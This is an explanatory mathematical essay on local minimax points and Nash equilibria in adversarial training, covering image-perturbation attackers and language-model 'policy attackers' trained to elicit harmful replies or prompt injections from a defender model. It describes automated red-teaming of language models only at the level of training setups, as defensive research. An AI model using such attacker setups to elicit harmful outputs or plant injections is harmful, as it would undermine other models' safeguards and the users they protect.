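# Local minimax points in nonconvex attacker-defender training of neural networks

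## The game between an attacker and a defender network

Adversarial training is a method for making a neural network harder to fool. An attacker searches for inputs on which the network, called the defender, fails. The defender then learns from those failures, and the search starts again. Researchers first applied the method to image classifiers, which can misclassify a cat as a dog when faint, carefully chosen noise is added to the image. AI companies now apply it to language models, where the dangerous inputs are text.

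Both uses fit one piece of mathematics. Let x stand for the defender's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Let y stand for whatever the attacker controls, and let f(x,y) be the harm or loss that results when the two meet. The defender wants f small and the attacker wants it large:

min over x ∈ X of max over y ∈ Y of f(x,y)

The expression is read from the inside out. "Max over y" means finding the attack that most harms a fixed defender. "Min over x" means choosing the defender for which this worst harm is smallest. X is the set of allowed weight settings, and Y is the set of allowed attacks. The attacker maximizes the same f that the defender minimizes, so one player's gain is the other's loss and the game is zero-sum.

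### Two attackers

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) is the source of the standard version of the game for images. A small network in the paper for reading handwritten digits classified 99.2% of clean test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a single-step attack changed the pixels' brightness by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

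In their game, the perturbation attacker may add a perturbation to each training image. Each perturbation must lie inside a fixed ball, which means that it can change no pixel value by more than some ε. For CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they set ε to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The attack y is the list of perturbations for all the training images, and f is the average loss on the perturbed images. (They write θ for the weights and δ for the perturbation, which are x and y here.) The loss on one image is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Since each perturbation affects only its own image, the maximum of f over y splits into a separate maximum for each image.

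In the second case, the policy attacker, y is the weights of a language model that writes prompts, x is the weights of the language model that answers them, and a judge, usually a third model, scores the answer. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, give the attacker a harmful objective and let it exchange messages with the defender. The judge then scores from 0 to 1 how far the reply fulfils the objective. The attacker's reward rises with that score, and the defender's reward is 1 minus it. So f(x,y) is the expected score over objectives, the attacker's prompts and the defender's replies. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use a score from −1 to 1 that is higher when the outcome is better for the defender, so f is minus their expected score.

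The zero-sum form is an idealisation in this second case. A defender that refuses every request would do almost no harm but would also be useless, so Bullwinkel and colleagues mix harmless requests into its training and reward helpful answers to them. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) reject the zero-sum form in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. They argue that an attacker whose reward is simply the negative of the defender's can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. They also penalise the attacker for drifting away from a reference language model, which keeps its prompts close to readable text and so limits which y the attacker will use.

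Companies use policy attackers to train commercial models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that learned by playing against a varied collection of defenders, all in training at the same time. OpenAI then used this attacker to generate attacks for training GPT‑5.6. The attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page, email or file that the defender reads while doing a task for someone else.

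### Slopes, peaks and bowls

Everything that follows depends on a few terms from calculus, and a curve in one variable is enough to explain them. Suppose that the defender is fixed and that the attacker controls a single number t. Let the harm be

g(t) = −3t⁴ + 4t³ + 12t².

The graph has two hills with a dip between them. The gradient of a function of one variable is its slope, which is zero at exactly three points on this curve.

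| t | Harm g(t) | Slope | Second derivative | Kind of point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | 0 | −36 | local maximum |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | local minimum |
| 2 | 32 | 0 | −72 | global maximum |

A local maximum is at least as high as every nearby point, while a global maximum is at least as high as every point. An attacker that starts at any t below 0 and climbs in small steps ends at −1, where the harm is 5. The harm values near −1 don't indicate that harm peaks at 32 on the other side of the dip.

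The second derivative measures how the slope changes. Where the slope is zero, a negative second derivative marks a hilltop and a positive one the bottom of a dip. With many variables, the gradient is a list of slopes, one for each variable, and the Hessian is a table of second derivatives. A point where all slopes are zero is a local maximum if the function curves downwards in every direction, and a local minimum if it curves upwards in every direction. The Hessian of a two-player function has a block for x alone, a block for y alone, and a mixed block that records how the defender's slopes change when the attacker moves.

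A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph, and concave if its negative is convex. For example, t² is convex and shaped like a bowl, while −t² is concave and shaped like a dome. Every local minimum of a convex function is global, and so is every local maximum of a concave one. If f were convex in x and concave in y, players who moved only by small improvements could not get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global. The curve g is neither convex nor concave.

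Even very small neural networks lose both shapes. The smallest two-layer network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. If it is trained to reproduce an input of 1, its squared error is (ab − 1)². This error is zero at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, but it is 1 halfway between them, at a = b = 0. A convex function cannot rise between two of its lowest points, so f is not convex in x. Larger networks have many more equivalent solutions, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the output unchanged.

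For the perturbation attacker, y passes through the same layers, which give the loss many local maxima in y. Mądry and colleagues ran gradient ascent from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of several images and found many distinct local maxima, about as far apart as random points in the ball. The loss dipped along the line between one maximum and another, but its values at the maxima were nearly equal. They took this as evidence that gradient ascent finds attacks about as good as any gradient method will find, though they did not rule out an isolated maximum with much higher loss. Their experiments covered perturbed images and don't show how local maxima are arranged for prompts.

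For the policy attacker, y is also the weights of a network, so f is not concave in y for the same kind of reason that it is not convex in x. Although text is made of discrete words, f still has slopes in y, because it averages the harm over all the prompts the attacker might write, weighted by their probabilities, and these probabilities change gradually with the weights. Training estimates the slopes from samples. In both cases, then, the game is nonconvex-nonconcave, meaning that f is neither convex in x nor concave in y.

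### Worst-case loss and the order of play

What the builder of a defender most wants to know about it is its worst-case loss,

φ(x) = max over y ∈ Y of f(x,y),

the harm done by the best attack that the rules allow. As Mądry and colleagues point out, a small enough φ(x) amounts to a guarantee, because it bounds the loss for every allowed attack, including those that nobody has tried. How small is small enough? An image that the classifier gets wrong has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, about 0.69, since the correct label then has a probability of one half or less. If φ(x) is 0.07, at most about one training image in ten can have any allowed perturbation that fools the classifier.

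The guarantee covers only the attacks in Y. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) lists what a real attacker may be able to do, from making changes that no human could notice, to making changes that keep the content recognisable, to using any input at all. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film it off a television, and viewers will tolerate the result. No small ball around the original video contains that attack. Adding attacks to Y can raise φ(x) but cannot lower it.

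In adversarial training, as in the definition of φ, the defender commits first and the attacker replies. This order can affect the outcome. Suppose the defender chooses x and the attacker chooses y, both between −1 and 1, and the harm is f(x,y) = (x − y)², so the defender wants the two numbers to be close and the attacker wants them far apart. If the defender commits first, the attacker chooses the endpoint farther from x, so φ(x) = (1 + |x|)². The defender's best choice is x = 0, with a harm of 1. If the attacker commits first, the defender chooses the same number and the harm is 0. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020) stress the importance of the order in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* The two orders give the same value for convex-concave f, but in general they don't for nonconvex-nonconcave f.

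The defender moves first because a model's weights are fixed when a company releases it, and anyone with access can then try one input after another. Gilmer and colleagues explain that the opposite order would be much easier for the defender. An attacker who had to commit without reference to the defender's model would in effect provide a fixed source of inputs, which the defender could sample and train on. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) adds that anyone who studies "white box" attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the model, assumes that the defender moves first, even if the paper doesn't say so. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) therefore set the standard that evaluations should measure how well a defence holds up against the strongest attacker who adapts to it.

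Companies can retrain their models. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a cycle for a browser agent in which an automated attacker finds a new class of attack, and the company trains an updated model against it and ships the result. The company still expects adversaries to keep adapting. Each release is a new first move in the game, and φ(x) describes how exposed that release is until the next one.

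In a conversation with a language model, the order looks reversed because the attacker picks a prompt and the defender reads it before picking a reply. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) models the exchange as this kind of game. This is compatible with the order in φ, which concerns a different choice. The weights x amount to a complete rule for answering any prompt, and the developer commits to that rule before the attacker chooses what to type. The formula of Liu and colleagues does reverse the order in φ. With the sign converted, it reads max over y of min over x, so the attacker commits to a way of writing prompts before the defender commits to a way of answering them.

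### The training loop

Nobody can compute φ(x) exactly for a network of useful size. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even for perturbations in a ball, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Training therefore alternates between two approximate steps.

The attack step improves the attacker while the defender stays fixed. For CIFAR10, Mądry and colleagues start each perturbation at a random point in the ball and take seven steps of size 2, each in the direction that raises the loss, pulling the result back into the ball whenever it leaves. Bullwinkel and colleagues use a policy attacker that makes several attempts at the same objective, and the update makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely.

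In the defence step, the defender adjusts its weights to reduce the harm while the attack stays fixed. Danskin's theorem supports this step when f is smooth and the fixed attack is a true maximum, because the slope of f with that attack held fixed then gives a direction in which φ also decreases. Mądry and colleagues concede that their networks are not smooth and that their attacks are only approximate maxima, but they rely on the observation that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

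Then the loop repeats. The perturbation attacker starts from scratch each time an image appears, while the policy attacker keeps its weights from one round to the next. Some developers, including Paulus and colleagues, update both players at once instead of alternating between them.

The loop may not converge. For example, if both players use full best replies in the game f(x,y) = (x − y)², starting from x = 0.2, where φ is 1.44, the attacker moves to −1 and the defender follows. The attacker then moves to 1, the defender follows again, and the cycle repeats forever. After every defence step the measured harm is 0, but φ is 4, which is worse than at the start.

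Real runs move in smaller steps, and many reach a state in which neither player improves any more. The training log then shows the harm done by the attacker that the run happened to produce. If the harm from other attacks on that defender looks like the curve g, and the attacker has stopped at t = −1, the log shows 5 while φ(x) is 32. What can we conclude about φ(x) when training stops changing the networks?

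## Global Nash equilibria and global minimax points

The harm in the training log would equal φ(x) if the run had stopped at either of two kinds of point, a global Nash equilibrium or a global minimax point. A pair (x*,y*) is a Nash equilibrium if neither player gains by changing its own choice while the other stays put. In symbols, for every allowed x and y,

f(x*,y) ≤ f(x*,y*) ≤ f(x,y*).

A global minimax point satisfies, for every allowed x and y,

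f(x*,y) ≤ f(x*,y*) ≤ max over y′ ∈ Y of f(x,y′).

The left-hand inequality is the same in both definitions and means that no allowed attack harms x* more than y* does, so φ(x*) = f(x*,y*). In the right-hand inequality, the Nash definition keeps the attack fixed at y* when comparing x* with another defender x, while the global minimax definition uses the worst attack on x. The minimax inequality therefore amounts to φ(x*) ≤ φ(x), which means that no other defender has a lower worst-case loss.

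Every Nash equilibrium is a global minimax point, because the best attack on any x does at least as much harm as y* does. The converse is false. In the game f(x,y) = (x − y)², with x and y between −1 and 1, the pair (0,1) is a global minimax point with a harm of 1. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because the defender can reduce the harm to 0 by moving to 1 while the attacker stays at 1.

A Nash equilibrium (x*, y*) has the further property that y* causes a loss of at least f(x*, y*) against every defender, so the attacker could announce y* in advance without doing worse. The defender can also commit first without doing worse, so the order of play doesn't matter and min-max equals max-min. A game in which these two values differ therefore has no Nash equilibrium. The extra property of a Nash equilibrium matters little to a company releasing a model, because attackers will move second anyway,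 and a global minimax point already gives the company the lowest worst-case loss it can get.

### A game with no Nash equilibrium

Jin and colleagues give a simple example, f(x,y) = sin(x + y), where x and y can be any real numbers. Each player uses a pure strategy, meaning a single choice made without randomising.

Both players control the same sum, s = x + y, and either can move it in either direction. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing s, so sin(s) would have to be −1 for the defender and 1 for the attacker, which is impossible. There is no local Nash equilibrium either, in which the players consider only small changes. The point s would have to be both a local minimum and a local maximum of the sine, and the sine has no such point because it is never flat over an interval. Jin and colleagues reach the same conclusion from second derivatives. The second derivatives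 in x and in y both equal −sin(x + y), which is 1 or −1 wherever the slopes are zero. Each such point is therefore a minimum in both variables or a maximum in both, whereas an equilibrium requires a minimum in the defender's variable and a maximum in the attacker's.

If the defender commits to x first, the attacker replies with y = π/2 − x and the harm is 1. This works for every x, so φ(x) = 1 everywhere and the min-max value is 1. If the attacker commits to y first, the defender replies with x = −π/2 − y, so the max-min value is −1 and the two values differ by 2, the full range of the sine.

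Every defender in this game belongs to a global minimax point, but each does as badly as possible in the worst case. A defender can therefore have the lowest φ of those available and still have an unacceptably high φ.

### Why a global minimax point usually exists

A global minimax point exists whenever f is continuous and X and Y are compact, which means closed and bounded when their elements are lists of numbers.

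To prove this, first fix a defender x. A continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, so some y in Y is a best attack on x, and φ(x) is well defined.

Next, φ is continuous. A continuous function on a compact set is uniformly continuous, so for any ε > 0 there is a distance δ such that moving the defender by less than δ changes f(x,y) by less than ε, whatever y is. Take two defenders x and x′ closer together than δ, and let y be a best attack on x. Then

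φ(x′) ≥ f(x′,y) > f(x,y) − ε = φ(x) − ε.

Swapping x and x′ gives φ(x) > φ(x′) − ε, so the two values differ by less than ε.

φ is a continuous function on the compact set X, so it reaches its smallest value at some x*. If y* is any best attack on x*, then (x*, y*) is a global minimax point.

The conditions are mild for image classifiers. The ball of perturbations is compact, and the cross-entropy of an ordinary network is continuous. The weights must be bounded, however. Otherwise, if a network already classifies every attacked image correctly, scaling up its last layer pushes the loss towards 0 without ever reaching it, so there is no best defender. The proof doesn't cover the error rate, which is discontinuous at the decision boundary. It also doesn't give a way to find a global minimax point, and finding one is NP-hard in general.

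### Generators and classifiers without a Nash equilibrium

The sine game is artificial, but *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) shows that some games people actually train also have no Nash equilibrium. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator learns to produce samples that resemble real data, and a discriminator learns to tell those samples from real ones. The generator minimises and moves first, so it plays the part of x, and the discriminator plays the part of y.

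In their theorem, the real data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ > 1 in every direction. The generator turns standard normal noise z into Wz + u. Because the matrix W is constrained not to stretch the noise in any direction, the generator's samples can never spread as widely as the data.

| Game | Allowed discriminators | Further condition | What the theorem rules out |
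|---|---|---|---|
| f-GAN, a family that includes the original GAN | All functions | Noise and data have the same dimension, and t²h″(t) never decreases, where h is the convex function that defines the family member | Global Nash equilibria |
| Second-order Wasserstein GAN | All functions that optimal-transport theory pairs with squared distance | None | Global Nash equilibria |
| Second-order Wasserstein GAN | Quadratic functions | None | Global and local Nash equilibria |
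| Wasserstein GAN | Functions with slope at most 1 | Noise and data are one-dimensional | Global Nash equilibria |

In the one-dimensional Wasserstein game, the harm f is the discriminator's average score on real data minus its average score on generated samples. The best available generator has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since the real data spread more widely, the best discriminator against it is D(s) = |s|, which scores a sample by its distance from 0. If that discriminator stays fixed, the generator can raise its own scores by shifting all its samples away from 0. With σ = 2, moving the generator's mean from 0 to 3 lowers f from about 0.80 to about −1.40, although its samples then look less like the data. Any Nash equilibrium would have to be a global minimax point, and this pair is the only candidate (adding a constant to D doesn't change f), so the game has no Nash equilibrium.

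Farnia and Ozdaglar show that when the mismatch is reversed, so that σ < 1 and the generator cannot shrink the noise, both kinds of Wasserstein game do have a Nash equilibrium. In one dimension, the best discriminator is then −|s|, and the generator gains nothing by moving away from 0. All these GANs also have a Nash equilibrium when some allowed generator reproduces the data distribution exactly. In that equilibrium, the discriminator gives every sample the same score. Farnia and Ozdaglar doubt that this case matters much in practice, because the usual forms of regularisation keep the generator from matching the training samples exactly.

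They also trained three standard GAN implementations on handwritten digits and, separately, on photographs of celebrities, for 200,000 generator steps per run. Then they froze the discriminator and trained the generator alone for 10,000 more steps. At a Nash equilibrium the generator's objective could not have fallen, but in all six runs it fell rapidly from the start, while the generated pictures lost all their quality.

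So none of the six runs had stopped at a Nash equilibrium, even a local one, though those games may have one elsewhere. The generators were producing good pictures before the freeze, and further training against a fixed discriminator ruined the generators. A defender that can still improve against a frozen attacker may therefore be a good one. Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a weaker notion, the proximal equilibrium, which lets the discriminator adjust to a limited extent.

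*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) shows that an attacker-defender game for classifiers has no pure Nash equilibrium. The defender sorts inputs into two classes, and the attacker can move each input by up to a fixed distance. In this game, f is the error rate after the attack minus λ times a penalty, with λ between 0 and 1. The penalty is either the share of inputs that the attacker moves or the average distance by which it moves them, and the result holds for both.

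The reason is easiest to see when the attacker is penalized for each input it moves. It then moves only the inputs it can push across the decision boundary. It pushes all the cats out of the strip just on the "cat" side of the boundary and pushes dogs in, so the defender's best reply is to relabel the strip as "dog". The old attack is then no longer the best one.

This argument depends on the attacker being penalized for moving inputs. Without this penalty, Pinot and colleagues describe a trivial equilibrium for two overlapping normal distributions on a line. The attacker pushes every input as far towards the boundary as it can, even inputs that it cannot get across, and the optimal boundary does not move. They also assume that inputs of both classes occur in every region of the input space. This is doubtful for photographs, since few pictures of cats could equally well be pictures of dogs.

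Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training "will never achieve a perfect defense". Their theorem supports this in the narrow sense that a defender that has fully adapted to one attack always faces a different best attack. It does not rule out a global minimax point, whose classifier has the lowest worst-case loss.

### Mixtures of defenders

Letting the players randomise can restore an equilibrium. In a mixed strategy, the defender chooses a probability distribution over X and the attacker chooses one over Y. Each draws its choice independently, and the harm is the average of f over the draws. Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that if f is continuous and X and Y are compact, a mixed Nash equilibrium always exists and the order of play makes no difference, even if f is not convex in the defender's choice or concave in the attacker's.

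In the sine game, the defender can lower the worst-case average harm from 1 to 0 by randomising between only two points, x = 0 and x = π, with equal probability. The average harm is then ½ sin(y) + ½ sin(y + π), which is 0 for every y. But in the game (x − y)², the defender gains nothing from randomising. The defender stays at x = 0, the attacker draws y = −1 or y = 1 with equal probability, and the value remains 1.

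These averages assume that the attacker chooses y without knowing which network is drawn. An attacker who learns which network is answering faces a single pure strategy again. An attacker who can submit the same input repeatedly and needs only one success is in effect in the same position, because the input will eventually reach a network on which it works.

Glicksberg's theorem doesn't apply to error rates, which are not continuous. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) covers this case. In its small example, inputs lie at three points on a line. Half are at 0 and belong to class −1, a quarter are at −1 and a quarter at 1, and both of these quarters belong to class +1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. One classifier answers +1 only to the left of −½, and the other only to the right of ½. Each misclassifies a quarter of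 the inputs without an attack and all of them under attack. If the defender picks between the two by tossing a coin, the attacker can fool it on inputs that start at 0 only half the time, and the error rate under attack drops to ¾.

The theorem of Meunier and colleagues requires a loss that stays between 0 and some fixed maximum and takes the higher value wherever it jumps as the input varies. The error rate qualifies if the classifier's underlying score is continuous. Under these conditions min-max equals max-min for mixed strategies, and for any δ > 0 the defender has a mixture whose worst-case loss is within δ of that common value. An exact equilibrium exists if the defender chooses among finitely many classifiers. With a continuum of classifiers, one exists if the set of weights is compact and the loss cannot drop suddenly as the weights move away from a given setting. The error rate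 can drop in this way, so in general the theorem guarantees only an approximate equilibrium for it.

How many networks does a mixture need? Jin and colleagues prove a bound for the case where f changes by at most L per unit of distance and X and Y have diameter at most D. A mixture of N equally likely defenders comes within ε of the mixed-equilibrium value if

N ≥ c · d · (LD/ε)² · log(LD/ε),

where d is the number of dimensions of the attacker's choice and c is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The proof draws N defenders at random from the ideal mixture. Against any one attack, their average harm is very likely to be close to the ideal. A sufficiently fine grid of attacks then stands in for all of Y, and the factor d arises because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension. The size of the defender doesn't enter into the formula at all.

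The bound is loose. For an attacker who controls a single CIFAR10 image, d is 3,072, so N is about 700,000 times c if LD = 1 and ε = 0.1. The sine game shows that a particular game may need a much smaller N, and the mixtures people have trained are tiny.

Pinot and colleagues train just two networks. They prove that, for any single classifier, adding a second one trained against the best attack on the first lowers the worst-case error, provided that the first is still drawn often enough. On CIFAR10 they report 55% accuracy under attack for their pair, compared with 42% for one adversarially trained network. They tested with attacks adapted to the mixture, but they caution that the method doesn't certify accuracy and that people always find better attacks. On the same images, Meunier and colleagues measured an improvement of only a little over 1% compared with standard adversarial training.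 Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

In *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) update the networks and their probabilities together, shifting probability towards networks with lower loss. They prove that an idealised version, running in continuous time over full probability distributions, converges to a mixed equilibrium. The proof does not extend to the practical algorithm, which keeps a fixed number of networks and takes discrete steps.

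### One network or many

The obvious objection to using mixtures of networks is that a deployed model is usually a single network. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020) raise this objection to earlier work on GANs in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*. They argue that distributions over a network's weights are impractical to work with, and that finding one is not quite the problem practitioners set out to solve. Moreover, a single generator trained against a single discriminator already gives excellent results, which a theory of mixtures does not explain.

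One option is to deploy the mixture. This takes little extra computation at run time, since only the network drawn has to run, but the developer must train and store every network in the mixture, and repeated attempts by the attacker weaken the guarantee.

Another reply is that one network can replace a mixture of several. Gidel and colleagues show that a network with Kp weights can compute the exact average of K networks with p weights each. For classifiers trained with cross-entropy, averaging the predicted probabilities is at least as good as drawing a network at random. This is because the negative logarithm is convex, so the loss of the average never exceeds the average of the losses, whatever the attack. One wide network can therefore match a mixture's guarantee without randomness.

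Averaging affects error rates less predictably. In the example of Meunier and colleagues, averaging the two classifiers' scores gives −½ everywhere, so the combined classifier always predicts −1. Its error rate is ½ under any attack, which beats the mixture's ¾. With other classifiers, the combined classifier can always misclassify an input that a randomly drawn one gets wrong two times in three. Meunier and colleagues also cite proofs that no convex loss is a reliable substitute for the error rate when inputs are under attack, so a guarantee about cross-entropy doesn't establish one about the error rate. They show that some single classifier is optimal if the classes are far enough apart, but leave open exactly when randomisation is necessary.

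Gidel and colleagues also prove an equilibrium theorem for single networks. It rests on a distinction between a network's weights and the function or distribution that the network represents. A GAN's objective is nonconvex-nonconcave in the weights, but it can still be convex-concave, or even linear on each side, in the generated distribution and the discriminator function. Their theorem assumes linearity on each side. With their order of arguments reversed to match f(x,y), it provides one pair of networks (x*,y*) with p weights each such that

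max over small y of f(x*,y) ≤ min over small x of f(x,y*) + ε + 2K/R.

R is a limit on the size of each weight, and K measures how sharply f changes with what the networks represent. "Small" networks have fewer weights than x* and y*, so neither player loses much more than ε to a smaller opponent.

The theorem covers only opponents with at most about ε√p weights, multiplied by a constant and reduced by a logarithmic factor, where p is the defender's number of weights. If ε√p is below 1, the theorem guarantees nothing. For a defender with a billion weights and ε = 0.01, ε√p is about 316, so leaving the constant aside, the guarantee holds only against attackers with a few hundred weights, while real attackers can be as large as the defender.

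The theorem also requires a player that represents a distribution to be a network built from rectified linear units (which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise), with a single number between 0 and 1 as its only random input. Gidel and colleagues believe that the type of unit matters little but expect the extension to more random inputs to be hard. They used 16 random inputs in an experiment on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two commanders divide their troops among battlefields, of which this version had three. Each player was one small network trained by gradient steps. As training continued, a best reply computed against 5,000 sampled strategies gained less and less, and the networks learned to avoid easily beaten plans such as spreading the troops evenly.

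Cross-entropy is not linear in a classifier's output, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover standard adversarial training of image classifiers. Gidel and colleagues acknowledge that the meaningful solution for adversarial training may be one that accounts for the order of play.

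## Local Nash equilibria and local minimax points

Gradient training moves both networks in small steps, so it depends only on the values of f near the current pair. When a run stops, we can conclude at most that no small change helps. Whether a change to the defender helps depends on whether the attacker can respond to it.

A pair (x*,y*) is a local Nash equilibrium if neither player gains by a small change while the other stays put. In symbols, there is a distance δ > 0 such that, for every x within δ of x* and every y within δ of y*,

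f(x*,y) ≤ f(x*,y*) ≤ f(x,y*).

Many papers call such a pair a local saddle point. The definition compares x* with nearby defenders while holding the attack fixed at y*, although a real attacker moves second and would adjust. Some simple games, such as sin(x + y), also have no local saddle point.

### Letting the attacker reply

Jin and colleagues proposed the local minimax point to respect the order of play. A pair (x*,y*) is a local minimax point if there are a distance δ₀ > 0 and a function h, with h(δ) → 0 as δ → 0, such that for every δ up to δ₀, every x within δ of x* and every y within δ of y*,

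f(x*,y) ≤ f(x*,y*) ≤ max over y′ within h(δ) of y* of f(x,y′).

The left-hand inequality is the same as before and makes y* a local best attack on x*. On the right, a defender that moves by up to δ now faces the best attack within h(δ) of y*, rather than y* itself. Setting h(δ) = 0 recovers the local Nash condition, so every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point.

An equivalent form is easier to picture. Let

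g_ε(x) = max over y within ε of y* of f(x,y)

be the locally worst harm, which is φ(x) with the attacker confined to a ball of radius ε around y*. For continuous f, Jin and colleagues prove that (x*,y*) is a local minimax point exactly when y* is a local maximum of f(x*,y) and x* is a local minimum of g_ε for every small enough ε > 0.

Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2022), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, drop the continuity assumption and show that it is enough to check a sequence of radii shrinking to zero. If x* is a local minimum of g_ε at one small radius, it remains one at any larger radius within which y* is still the best attack on x*, because increasing the radius cannot lower g_ε at other defenders, while g_ε(x*) stays at f(x*,y*). The same argument shows that it doesn't matter how distance is measured.

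The local minimax points of the sine game are the pairs at which sin(x + y) = 1, such as those with x + y = π/2. If the defender shifts by 0.01 in either direction, the attacker shifts by 0.01 the other way and restores the harm to 1.

One reason the attacker's radius should differ from the defender's is that x and y have different units. The defender changes weights, while a perturbation attacker changes brightness, and measuring brightness from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 multiplies the size of every perturbation by 255. A definition that fixed the ratio of the two radii would depend on this choice of scale.

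Another reason is that the attacker may have to move much farther than the defender. Zhang and colleagues give the example f(x,y) = −x² + xy³ at the point (0,0). Against x = 0 every attack does a harm of 0, so y = 0 is a local best attack, tied with all the others. If the defender moves to x = 0.001, the attacker needs y = 0.1 to bring the harm back up to 0, which is a hundred times as far. If the defender moves by a millionth, the attacker needs 0.01, which is ten thousand times as far. In general, if the defender moves by δ, the required radius is the cube root of δ. This still shrinks to zero as δ does, so (0,0) is a local minimax point.

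The definition is local because it requires h(δ) to shrink to zero. Yurii Evtushenko's similar 1974 definition lacks this requirement, so attacks far from y* can determine whether a pair qualifies.

In *Calm local optimality for couple-constrained minimax problems*, Ma and Ye (2025) study calm local minimax points, a narrower class for which h(δ) is at most a constant times δ. The origin is not a calm local minimax point of −x² + xy³, because no constant is large enough. Ma and Ye argue that many published results about local minimax points implicitly rely on calmness.

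### Tests with slopes and curvature

We can use derivatives to test for both kinds of point, since nobody can check every nearby attack and defender. If f is smooth and (x*,y*) is not on the boundary of the allowed choices, either kind of point must be stationary, meaning that all slopes of f are zero there.

For a local Nash equilibrium this is immediate, since each player is at a local optimum of its own variable. For a local minimax point it takes a short argument. Suppose the defender still had a downhill direction and took a small step along it to x, and the attacker replied with y′. Because y* is a local best attack on x*,

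f(x,y′) − f(x*,y*) ≤ f(x,y′) − f(x*,y′).

The right-hand side is the change in harm from the defender's step with the attack held at y′. Since y′ is close to y*, the slope there is almost the same as at y*, so the change is negative. The harm would then fall for every nearby reply by the attacker, which contradicts the definition.

On the boundary of the allowed set, a slope may be nonzero if following it would lead outside the set. For example, an attack on the edge of the perturbation ball can be locally optimal even though the harm keeps rising beyond the edge.

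The two definitions part ways over curvature. Take one variable for each player, and let x and y now stand for small moves away from a stationary pair. Write A for the second derivative in x, B for the one in y and C for the mixed one. The harm then changes by approximately

½Ax² + Cxy + ½By².

The condition for a local Nash equilibrium involves changing one player's move while the other's stays fixed, so the mixed term has no effect, and A > 0 with B < 0 is enough.

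At a local minimax point the attacker replies to the defender's move x. If B < 0, the best reply is y = −(C/B)x, and substituting it gives a change of

½(A − C²/B)x².

The Schur complement A − C²/B is the curvature of the harm as the defender moves and the attacker keeps readjusting, whereas A is the curvature with the attack held fixed. Since B is negative, −C²/B is never negative, so the attacker's response never reduces the curvature. A local minimax point can therefore have A < 0, in which case the defender could reduce the harm by moving if the attack stayed fixed.

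With many variables, A, B and C are blocks of the Hessian, and the Schur complement is A − CB⁻¹Cᵀ. In the table, "> 0" means upward curvature in every direction, and "≥ 0" means no downward curvature in any direction.

| Test at a stationary pair | Local Nash equilibrium | Local minimax point |
|---|---|---|
| Must hold | A ≥ 0 and B ≤ 0 | B ≤ 0 and, if B < 0, A − CB⁻¹Cᵀ ≥ 0 |
| Is enough | A > 0 and B < 0 | B < 0 and A − CB⁻¹Cᵀ > 0 |

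Jin and colleagues call a pair that passes the bottom-right test a strict local minimax point. Strict points are always calm, because the attacker's best reply is proportional to the defender's move. The local minimax points of the sine game are not strict, because A, B and C all equal −1 there, so the Schur complement is 0 and the test is inconclusive.

A local minimax point with A < 0 would explain why the generators in Farnia and Ozdaglar's GAN runs kept lowering their loss against a frozen discriminator, but the experiments don't prove that the runs had reached such a point.

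The curvature test for local minimax points needs B < 0, meaning that the harm curves downward in every direction from y*. In −x² + xy³, both B and C are 0 at the origin and A is −2. The defender still can't gain by a small move from the origin, because the locally worst harm, ε³|x| − x², has a sharp corner at x = 0 and rises on both sides of it. Zhang and colleagues therefore apply a curvature test only in critical directions, those in which the locally worst harm has zero slope for all small ε, and this example has no such directions.

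An attacker network often has flat directions of this kind. In a two-layer network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged. The same kind of rescaling is possible at each hidden unit in a network of rectified linear units. When y is the weights of such a network and the harm depends only on its output, B cannot be negative in every direction, so no local minimax point of the game can be strict.

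### Four small games

In the game x² − y², the pair (0,0) is both a local Nash equilibrium and a local minimax point. Here A = 2, B = −2 and C = 0. Because there is no mixed term, the attacker's best response does not depend on the defender's choice, and the Schur complement equals A.

In −x² + 5xy − y², the pair (0,0) is a local minimax point but not a local Nash equilibrium. Now A = −2, B = −2 and C = 5. With the attack frozen at 0, a defender that moves to x = 0.1 lowers the harm from 0 to −0.01. The attacker's best reply is y = 2.5x = 0.25, which lifts the harm to

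−0.01 + 0.125 − 0.0625 = 0.0525.

The Schur complement gives the same answer. It is −2 + 25/2 = 10.5, and half of 10.5 times 0.1² is 0.0525.

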